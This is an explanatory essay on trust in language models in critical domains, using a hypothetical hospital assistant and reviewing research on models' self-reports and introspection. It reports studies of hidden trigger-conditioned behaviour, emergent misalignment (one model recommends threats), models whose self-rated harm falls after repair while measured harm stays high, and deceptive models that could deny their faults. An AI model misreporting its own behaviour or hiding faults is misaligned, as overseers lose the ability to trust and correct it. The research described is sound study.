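# Trust in AI systems in critical domains and the role of behavioural transparency

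## What it means to trust a language model in a critical domain

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers feed the network a vast body of writing and have it assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

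A network at this stage makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write five more, because questions follow one another in exam papers. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these are answers for it to imitate. In other cases, the model produces its own answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of rules. A developer who wants a model to admit that it cannot find a dose, instead of guessing one, chooses examples and scores that favour the admission, then tests whether the model has learned to make it. The model may do so in some situations but not others, and the training may have unintended side effects.

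The weights only partly determine what a user sees. A model computes the probability of each possible next word from its context, which is all the text it has been given, including standing instructions from the deployer (the organisation that puts the model into use), documents from a database and the user's question, plus its own answer so far. Changing any of these changes the probabilities. For example, an instruction to keep answers short can lead the model to leave out a warning. The software also usually picks the next word partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. "The model's behaviour" therefore refers to a spread of outputs over many situations, and two hospitals that license the same model can end up with systems that behave quite differently.

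Trust matters most in a critical domain, a field such as medicine, law, finance or infrastructure in which one wrong output can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. High average accuracy offers little reassurance there. A translation app that garbles one menu in a thousand is still good, but whether a prescribing aid that misses one lethal drug combination in a thousand is good depends on how many the staff would have missed without it and whether they still check. The people harmed also often have no say in whether the model is used. A patient may never see the software that drafted the prescription, and a loan applicant may see only the refusal.

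### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, according to the definition Ferrario (2026) borrows from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Ferrario's examples of things people rely on are a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide. A person can act on such a supposition without believing it. Nurses on a night ward with no pharmacist on duty rely on their drug-checking software even if they all think poorly of it.

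Someone who trusts a system accepts being vulnerable to what it does because they believe it will meet a stated expectation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much of the later research builds, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and points out that many other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. How often staff use a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether they trust it.

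Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to meet the user's expectation. Trust and trustworthiness can easily exist without each other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and they could have seen nothing in the consulting room that gave them reason not to.

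### Trust as belief in a contract

"Do you trust it?" is too vague a question to answer about a language model. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make it answerable by asking what exactly the person trusts the system to do. They call this the contract. It can be explicit or implicit, and it has nothing to do with the purchase agreement. Their definitions are short:

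- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person trusts the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this sense and accept vulnerability to its actions.
- A person distrusts the model if they perceive it as incapable of maintaining the contract and for that reason do not accept the vulnerability.

Trust in this sense requires risk, so the person must believe that something bad could happen. This rules out many laboratory studies in which volunteers rate their "trust" in a program that labels film reviews, because nothing happens to them if a label is wrong.

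A hypothetical hospital uses a language model as an assistant on its wards. When a patient is ready to go home, the assistant drafts the discharge summary from the patient's record and flags drug conflicts, and a doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft. The assistant's contract might require that every diagnosis, drug and dose in the draft have a source in the record. The assistant would also have to flag every conflict between two listed drugs, or between a drug and a recorded allergy, that appears in the hospital's own reference list. Where the record is silent or contradicts itself, the draft would have to mark the gap without filling it. These terms would apply only to adult inpatients, so they would not cover newborns.

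The last clause is there because a contract applies in a particular context. A medical classifier can do well on cases that resemble its training examples and badly on cases with rare features, as Jacovi and colleagues note, even though the task looks the same to the user. Trust can also differ between parts of the contract. A doctor might sensibly trust the assistant to copy doses but distrust it on allergies, and a single score for "trust in the assistant" would be useless because it would average the two.

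Even trusting a model to be right takes more than knowing how often it is right. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. One guesses at random. The other is usually right about some groups of people and usually wrong about others, and an explanation reveals which. A user can rely on the biased model in the cases where it tends to be right, but has no such option with the random one. On this view, the user needs to know the pattern that separates the good answers from the bad ones.

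The most useful part of the account is its test for *warranted* trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a well-funded company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and a doctor trusts the model because of the interface. The company's money explains both the accuracy and the interface, so the doctor happens to trust a good model. But the trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well, because the doctor would trust it just as much if the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same.

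Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, change how trustworthy the model actually is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Our hospital could try this on fictitious patients by switching off the allergy check for half the doctors without telling them. Those doctors would start checking more closely only if they learned of the missed allergies. Warranted trust therefore requires a good system, attentive users, and a way for those users to learn how the system behaves.

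The definition requires only that a change in trustworthiness could in theory change the trust, with no limit on how long that takes. A doctor who stops trusting a model only after a third patient has been poisoned still satisfies it, but a hospital will want the doctor's trust to change much sooner.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from behaviour

One source of warranted trust is an understanding of how the system reaches its answers, which Jacovi and colleagues call *intrinsic* trust. They compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand the actual reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict, can earn an expert's trust this way, but not the trust of a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning in that field looks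 like, however readable the chart is.

Language models make this route hard even for experts. No clinician can follow billions of weights, and the reasons a model writes out for its answer may not be the factors that produced it. Software that explains the model offers limited help, because it has to be checked too. Durán and Pozzi describe a regress in which the explaining tool may itself be biased or leave out something important, so checking it takes another tool, and this continues until people either find a tool simple enough to inspect by hand or trust one without checking it.

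*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour. A doctor trusted in this way has a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school with strict examinations. For a model, the evidence may be an expert's verdict, records from actual use, or results on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Records from use are the most realistic, but the hospital cannot choose which cases turn up, and often nobody knows the right answer afterwards. A test set lets the hospital choose the cases. It can fill one with allergic patients to examine a single clause of the contract, for example, but those cases may not resemble the ones seen on the ward.

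Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. An evaluation's known answers may contain errors or be out of date, as when last year's test omits a drug that came onto the market last month. The score may also measure something other than whether the model fulfils the contract. For example, a summary can score well for resembling what a doctor would have written and still contain an invented dose.

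A harder problem with track records is that they may not settle whether to trust a system in a particular case. Durán and Pozzi discuss computational reliabilism, the view that people may justifiably believe a program's output without examining its inner workings if validation, sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny support its overall reliability. They imagine a diagnostic system with an excellent record that tells a patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable overall, but the view gives no clear answer about whether the physicians are still entitled to rely on it, and such cases are the main worry in a critical domain. The miss might be a rare error of the kind the record led people to expect, or the first sign that the system fails on a whole class of patients. Telling these apart requires more evidence about similar patients.

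### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers would object to saying that we trust software. The objection goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* uses this line as a starting point for distinguishing trust from reliance. An alarm clock that breaks may disappoint its owner, but it has not betrayed anyone. Baier's explanation is that we trust people to act out of goodwill towards us, which a clock cannot do.

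*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out an argument that AI systems cannot be trustworthy. On this view, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations, and AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because applying either word to them is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

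The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its first premise, that trust depends on goodwill. This premise is weaker than it looks, even for trust between people. We trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster, in an example from Richard Holton, relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. If goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust between people, a machine's lack of it is a weaker reason to conclude that we cannot trust the machine. Other candidates for the "extra factor" that turns reliance into trust, such as a moral commitment, do exclude machines, but philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

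Durán and Pozzi survey competing views of trust in AI without choosing between them. Some of the writers they discuss grant AI systems a thin kind of agency, while others hold that trusting AI really means trusting the people who build and run it. The second view is attractive, but the builders of a system that learns cannot always foresee what it will do. Durán and Pozzi recommend establishing whether a system is reliable before asking whether it can be an object of moral trust. They also insist that reliability alone is not enough. One research team reported about 95% accuracy for a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Even if that figure is sound, a judge who sentenced people by their facial features would be violating their rights. The contract account can accommodate this example by treating "predicts the label" and "respects due process" as separate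 contracts, of which the network could satisfy at most the first.

Ferrario treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that belongs to it, rather than looking for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. That quantity is roughly how little monitoring the relying person does and how confident they are of a good result. In his example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to read X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but to do so he rereads the documentation, stops other doctors for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues get the same results with far less effort, so on Ferrario's account they trust the system more.

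Trust in this sense can be measured, but it also means that a doctor who signs everything unread trusts the system a great deal. Ferrario therefore adds that the reliance should be appropriate and should rest on the system's real capabilities, which brings his account close to warranted trust. Durán and Pozzi raise a fair objection to an earlier version of the idea: it is unclear why relying on something *without checking* it, as many people do with light bulbs, should count as more than relying on it.

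Reserving the word "trust" for people also has a practical drawback, because we could then no longer speak of distrusting a machine, only of using it or not. A nurse whose hospital has made the assistant compulsory may use it every day and still check each line with suspicion. "Distrust" describes her attitude well, and she may want the word when she complains. Either vocabulary works as long as speakers know which one they are using. Problems arise when they mix the two, for example by calling a product trustworthy because it scored well and then expecting it to be as loyal as a good colleague.

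Whether the right word is trust or reliance hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant. The hospital needs to know how often the assistant misses an allergy, for which patients, and who will catch the miss. The dispute matters to a regulator because it affects who gets blamed. Critics such as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson fear that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines to push responsibility onto the machine. The remedy is to give developers and deployers legal duties, which a legislature can do without settling what trust is. The contract account fits this remedy well, as Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer.

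### Appropriate reliance

More trust is not always better, and engineers learned this long before language models. Lee and See open with pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. They set beside these the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Relying on automation where it does not deserve it is *misuse*; rejecting it where it would have helped is *disuse*. The aim is appropriate reliance, which for a single piece of advice comes down to four cases:

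| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate self-reliance |

Ferrario, drawing on work by Max Schemmer and colleagues, uses this scheme for decisions made with AI advice. It is a simplification, since a doctor can follow part of a suggestion, or reject bad advice and still make a bad decision. The hospital assistant also gives advice when it flags nothing, because an unflagged drug list suggests that the drugs are safe together. A doctor who accepts that without checking may be in the bottom left cell without having read a false statement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual scrutiny, makes people more likely to end up in that cell.

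Doctors can't use the table at the bedside, because a doctor who knew which row applied wouldn't need advice. Researchers can fill in the cells because they know the answers to their test cases, but a hospital can do so only later, by audit. Meanwhile, the doctor has to rely on general trust, and Lee and See distinguish three ways in which that trust can match or fail to match the system's abilities. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust matches the level of capability. *Resolution* is whether differences in capability are reflected in differences in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

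A user's trust in a language model can be well calibrated and still not help her avoid its errors. Suppose an AI assistant's drug advice is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a doctor believes exactly that. Her trust is perfectly calibrated. But if she can't tell which five cases are wrong, and is herself right less often than the assistant, her best policy is to follow its advice every time, including the five times it is wrong. To do better, she needs to know something about where the errors fall, for instance that four of the five involve patients with kidney disease.

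Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers have not settled on a single definition of appropriate trust. Studies often confuse it with appropriate reliance, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Hospitals are safer tracking reliance, because a doctor's trust in a model can harm patients only when she acts on its output.

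### Behavioural transparency

The doctor in the calculation lacked information about what the model does, rather than about how it works inside. Lee and See distinguish what automation does (its performance) from how it operates and why its designers built it. Behavioural transparency concerns performance. It means that people outside the developer's team have access to evidence about what a system does across situations and how often.

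Each part of that definition excludes something vendors commonly offer. A demonstration shows what the system can do once, in a situation the vendor picked. An average score shows how often something happens but not in which situations. If no outsider may examine the vendor's internal test results, however thorough, the hospital is left trusting the vendor. Jacovi and colleagues class this as trust in people by proxy and exclude it from their account of trust in AI. For the assistant, behavioural transparency would mean something like a table of missed and false drug flags by patient type and conflict type, with enough detail about the method for another hospital to repeat the count.

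In writing about AI, "transparency" usually concerns a system's mechanism. A developer may publish its training data, code or weights, and researchers may try to trace the computation inside the network. Durán and Pozzi report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened in a particular run. A hospital could hold all of the assistant's weights on its own servers and still not know how often the assistant overlooks a penicillin allergy, since nobody can read that number off the weights. The hospital has to run the assistant and count the errors. A company could also keep its weights secret and still let outside testers measure the error rate very well.

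The two kinds of openness help each other. Published weights let anyone test a model without asking permission, and they guarantee that it does not change between tests. Knowledge of the mechanism can suggest where to look for failures, and it may be the only guide to untested situations. Behavioural evidence covers only the cases somebody tried, with the instructions and documents in place at the time, and a new version of the model or a rewritten instruction can put it out of date.

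It is also expensive to collect. Asking the model itself is much cheaper, and a doctor who asks how often it misses allergies will get a fluent answer at once. Whether that answer is evidence depends on how accurately the model describes its own behaviour.

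## Behavioural self-awareness and the evidence from retrained models

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, call a model behaviourally self-aware if it can accurately describe its own policies without relying on examples in its context. A policy is any systematic pattern in what the model does, such as picking the riskier of two bets. A doctor who asks the ward assistant how often its drafts leave out allergies is asking about such a pattern. The condition about examples matters because an assistant with twenty of its own drafts in its context could notice the missing allergies as any reader would, and the doctor would not learn whether it could have described the habit unaided.

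The definition does not mention consciousness or any particular process inside the network. It compares a description with conduct, so a tester can check the match by counting. Several other abilities go by similar names, and a model can have one without the others:

| Ability | What the ward assistant might write | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural self-awareness | "I tend to miss penicillin allergies." | Run it on many records of allergic patients and count the misses |
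| Awareness of internal states | "Kidney disease is on my mind as I read this." | Measure or alter the activity inside the network |
| Knowing whether an answer is right | "I am 80% sure of this dose." | Look up the correct dose, for many such answers |
| Faithful explanation | "I lowered the dose because of her age." | Change the age and see whether the dose changes |
| Knowing that it is an AI | "I am a language model." | Read the product documentation |

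Honesty has no row in the table because it applies to every ability listed. An honest model reports what it takes to be true, whether or not it is right. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looking Inward* that predicting one's own answer differs from knowing that the answer is correct, because the answer comes from the model itself, while its correctness depends on facts the model cannot access directly. Knowing that it is an AI is the least informative ability in the table. Developers can train a model to say what it is, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model can describe anything else about itself.

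### Four borderline cases

Suppose the assistant has a habit of leaving out allergies and could describe the habit, but denies it when a doctor asks. It is dishonest, but it still meets the definition of self-awareness, which concerns what a model *can* describe. In a footnote, Betley and colleagues exclude models trained to hide what they know. A hospital has to consider such models, because it can't tell from a denial alone whether the model is lying or unaware of the habit.

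Another assistant says that it sometimes invents references. This is true, and it had no examples to look at, but it is only repeating what people write about AI assistants in general. It would say the same even if its developer had recently fixed the fault. Betley and colleagues' definition would still count this as behavioural self-awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard, *grounding*, which requires the description to depend causally on the thing described, so that if the thing changed, the description would change too. Lindsey applies this standard to internal states, but it works equally well for habits. It also closely resembles the test for warranted trust, because a doctor whose trust should follow the system's quality needs self-reports that change with that quality.

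A third assistant reads ten thousand of its own past drafts, compares them with the patients' records and reports how many allergies it missed. It relies on examples, so it doesn't meet the definition of behavioural self-awareness. The hospital might well prefer it anyway. It has done an audit that another program or a clerk could repeat, and the evidence comes from the logs rather than from any special knowledge the model has of itself.

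Finally, an assistant may still describe its old behaviour after its vendor has updated the model. Users are less likely to suspect the error if its earlier descriptions were accurate. Testers can also end up relying on outdated measurements. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so testers have to measure it again after the training.

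### Habits that researchers trained in

To test self-awareness, researchers need a habit that they are sure the model has, and the simplest way to get one is to train it into the model. Betley and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 500 multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. One offered a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% probability of $100. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to always take the riskier option. They trained a second copy on the opposite answers, so that it always took the safer one. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance", and nothing in the training data described the pattern.

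The researchers then put seven questions to each copy, in several wordings. In some, they asked directly for a preference between risk and safety or for a score from 0 to 100. In one indirect question, they told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked what photosynthesis is. When asked for one word describing its attitude to risk, the risk-seeking copy gave "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse copy gave "cautious" every time. The original GPT-4o gave a mixture, most often "balanced" and "cautious". Across the set of questions, the two copies differed in the expected direction, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

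The flipped answers matter more than any of the percentages because they rule out the possibility that a model describes itself correctly only by repeating common opinion. Both copies started from the same model, with the same general knowledge of AI assistants, and were given the same questions. Only the choices differed, so the difference in self-description must come from them.

The effect also appears outside betting. In a game called Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without saying it first. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on winning games with the secret word "bark". The player's own lines in the training dialogues never contained the word. The resulting models could pick it out of a list of 100 words with over 90% accuracy. They did less well on questions about the goal itself, though still better than GPT-4o without the fine-tuning. The group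 also fine-tuned models on code with security holes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that one such model states, "The code I write is insecure".

### What the models got wrong about themselves

When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" is, the risk-seeking models tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than themselves. This looks more like a general tendency to give risk-related answers than like self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues largely removed the effect by adding training questions about other named people, answered in GPT-4o's ordinary way, and the fix also worked for people who did not appear in the training data. A model can therefore learn to attribute a habit specifically to itself, but it may need training examples that contrast its behaviour with that of others.

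Some evidence also suggested that models learn facts about themselves less readily than facts about others. In one version of the game, the model steered towards one word as itself and another when playing a character named Quanta-Lingua. It was later given a word and asked who was more likely to steer towards it, with a tempting invented name as the wrong answer. The models gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40 when that was correct, but gave "you" only 0.18 when "you" was correct. Betley and colleagues speculate that earlier training had left the model with preconceptions about itself. If so, years of training assistants to call themselves safe could make it harder for them to report a newly acquired fault.

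Faults that appear only under certain conditions are the hardest to find by ordinary testing, so a hospital would especially want the model to report them. The results for this kind of conditional behaviour were much weaker. Betley and colleagues trained models to pursue the word "bark" when the user mentioned a made-up region code beginning with 392, and "ring" when the code began with 718. When asked whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, these models gave "yes" a probability of 0.95. Control models, trained on the same material but with codes and words paired at random, gave it 0.75.

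The difference is real, but detecting it requires a matched control model. A hospital has only one assistant, which would probably lean towards "yes" even without a hidden trigger. The models also could not name the trigger when asked which code went with "bark". Betley and colleagues attribute this to the *reversal curse*, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". Here, the models were trained to give the word for a code but were tested on giving the code for a word. An assistant that ignores allergies whenever a record comes from one clinic might therefore report that something affects its behaviour without being able to name the clinic.

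### A simpler explanation

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training on bets changes what a model says about itself. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, the same kind of training and examined its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The fine-tuning had done little more than add one fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations, almost regardless of the text. When the researchers trained such a vector directly and added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, that model described its attitude to risk about as well as a fine-tuned one.

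For the safe habit, the researchers could partly read the vector by checking which words it made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", "reductions" and words for "reduce" in several other languages, but also "clarinet". The training seems to push the whole model towards caution, which leads it both to choose safe bets and to answer "cautious" when asked to describe itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports similar evidence that one very small add-on to a network, or a single vector, was enough to produce the self-descriptions, and that the vectors were specific to each domain.

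This account would also explain the Lucy result, since a general push towards risk would affect answers about anyone. The self-reports are still accurate, and they change when the habit changes. But the account gives a reason to doubt that the result extends to the faults that worry a hospital. Any model has learned the concept "risky", and a word for it, from ordinary text. It has no such ready-made concept for "misses penicillin allergies when the record lists them under an old brand name", and there may be no single push that produces both the omission and its description. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not test a fault of that kind, but it fits their experiment with hidden triggers, in which models learned the triggered behaviour almost perfectly but reported it poorly.

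### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Even a grounded self-report is of limited use if an outsider with the same evidence could be just as accurate. Binder and colleagues tested whether models have *privileged access*, meaning knowledge about themselves that an equally informed observer lacks. They asked a model to imagine receiving a prompt and predict a property of its answer, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth. They then ran the prompt and compared the answer with the prediction.

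At first the models were poor at predicting their own behaviour, doing no better overall than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against Llama's 36.6%. More training did not help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

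A further experiment tested whether a model keeps describing its old behaviour after retraining has changed it. Binder and colleagues first trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The self-predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, but they were still wrong about it in most of these cases.

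Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second letter of its answer by silently working out the answer and then reading off the letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense, because the model could do the task and report the result without representing anything about its own states. This distinction need not matter to a hospital if the model's predictions about itself are accurate.

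The hospital would care about where the models fail. They could not predict the length of a long answer, the main character of a story they would write or the tone of their own film review. A model that predicts its behaviour by simulating it in a moment's computation would fail at such tasks, and this matters to a hospital because discharge summaries are long answers. The models' advantage over outsiders also disappeared when the task was to predict whether they would give way to the user, which matters a great deal in medicine. Asked whether Llama would change its answer under a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against 50% for guessing. Llama's accuracy was decent, but the hospital could have got equally good predictions from another model.

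### Models made harmful and then repaired

Preferring risky bets and choosing odd letters are very different from harming a patient. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied behaviour closer to such harm in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more widely. They took three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) and trained copies on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. One model then recommended threats as a way to win respect in personal relationships.

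They then tried to repair each harmful model by training it on the same questions with correct answers, or on secure code. They compared 15 models in total, of which three were original, six harmful and six repaired. To measure harm, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, had a GPT-4.1 judge score them, and counted only the worst of the ten. To measure self-assessment, they asked each model whether it was harmless or harmful, in four formats that included ratings and a forced choice. Both measures used a scale from 0 to 1.

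Measured harm and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The models that did more harm mostly rated themselves as more harmful, even though they were shown no examples of their conduct. This is impressive, but the 15 models descend from only three, and much of the agreement comes from the large contrast between the original models and the harmful ones.

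The repaired trivia models tell a different story. On average, their self-rated harm fell to 0.14 while their measured harm stayed at 0.43:

| Trivia models | Measured harm before repair | Self-rated harm before repair | Measured harm after repair | Self-rated harm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 full | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
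| Average | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The difference between measured harm (0.43) and self-rated harm (0.14) does not show how far the models misreport their behaviour, because the two scales measure different things and the same score need not mean the same thing on both. It is safer to compare how far each measure returned towards the original models' averages, which were 0.07 for measured harm and 0.02 for self-rated harm. The self-ratings returned about 80% of the way, and the behaviour only about 44%.

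The worst-of-ten rule may explain part of the gap. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten will produce at least one in about 65% of batches of ten, so a repaired model could score badly here even if its typical answer were fine. "Harmless" might then fairly describe its usual behaviour. That offers little reassurance in a critical domain, where the damage comes from the rare harmful answers.

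The models' self-ratings also did not always rank them in the correct order of measured harm. The repaired nano trivia model had a measured harm of 0.60 but rated itself 0.17, while the nano model trained on insecure code, before any repair, had a measured harm of only 0.21 but rated itself 0.27. Anyone who chose between the two by their self-ratings would have picked the one with nearly three times the measured harm. The repaired code models did better, with an average measured harm of 0.24 and an average self-rating of 0.23. But a deployer who has just retrained a faulty model cannot tell from its answers which of these outcomes the repair produced.

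Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-reports as a complement to behavioural tests and warn that a deceptive model could misreport. The trivia result is troubling even if no deception was involved, because training on correct answers may have restored the self-description more easily than the behaviour. A hospital would most naturally use self-reports to check whether a repair had worked, but these self-reports were least reliable after a repair.

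### Looking for awareness of internal states

All of this evidence compares a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead compared a model's reports with its internal states. A model's report that it is thinking about bread is hard to check because nobody knows what the correct answer is. Lindsey addressed this with *concept injection*, which inserts a representation of a chosen concept into the model's internal activations, so that researchers know what an accurate report would mention.

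Lindsey tests whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. He first records the model's activations when it reads a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents bread. He then adds this vector to the model's activations while it reads an unrelated prompt, which explains that a researcher may inject thoughts and asks whether the model detects one. The model succeeds only if it says that it notices something before it mentions the word, and then names the concept correctly. If it mentioned bread first, it might be inferring the injection from its own output.

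Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer of the network and the best injection strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied any injected thought, but added that the ocean remained calm. He writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Success also depended on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

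The two most capable models performed best, which gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, but among the other models capability predicted performance poorly.

Later work on open models, whose weights anyone can inspect, has identified part of the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in the version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights to two stages. Many small features of the network respond to a disturbance in the activations, and together they suppress a second group, the "gates", which otherwise push the model towards its default answer of "no". The circuit is absent before developers turn the network into an assistant. Naming the concept relies largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which helps to explain why, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong word, frequently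 "apple".

How much a model reports also depends on how it tends to answer. In the Gemma model, removing the internal direction behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to false alarms in 7.3% of trials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a background document about introspection improved the accuracy of Qwen-32B but cut that of Llama 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A hospital that rewrote its AI assistant's standing instructions could change what the assistant reports about itself without changing anything else.

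Singh and colleagues doubt that detection is introspection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are always true together, so a model that only notices oddity would pass. They added a third condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, and nobody alters its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classed this as an injected thought. Even when they had the option to attribute the oddity to the prompt, they could not tell odd prompts from altered activations. The circuit in Gemma shows that detection is more than a general tendency to say "yes", but it does not answer this objection, because one would expect to find a detector of disturbances whether the model introspects or only notices oddity. Singh and colleagues did not have access to the Claude models, so Opus 4.1 might do better on their test.

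*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* itself recommends treating these reports as "an auxiliary signal rather than an authority" in safety-critical settings. Even a perfect detector of injected thoughts would not be enough to answer the doctor's question, "How often do you miss allergies?" An injected thought is a state of the network at one moment in one run, whereas a miss rate describes thousands of runs on different patients, none of whom is in the assistant's context when it reads the question. The internal state it would have to inspect may not exist. An overlooked allergy may also leave nothing unusual to detect if the model never registered it.

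A model could still learn its miss rate in other ways. Training might leave a trace of the habit, as it did with the risky bets, or the model could read the logs. It might also simulate a large sample of cases, though Binder and colleagues' models could manage only single short answers. The risky bets are the most encouraging precedent, but in that study the researchers trained in one simple habit with hundreds of consistent examples, whereas the assistant on the ward has acquired thousands of tendencies, most of which nobody chose.

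## Whether ordinary models can predict what they will do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested released models without first training any special habit into them. They compared each model's predictions about itself with its measured behaviour. The test covered twelve entries from six companies. Half were small or medium-sized models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The rest were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with and without brief written reasoning before the answer.

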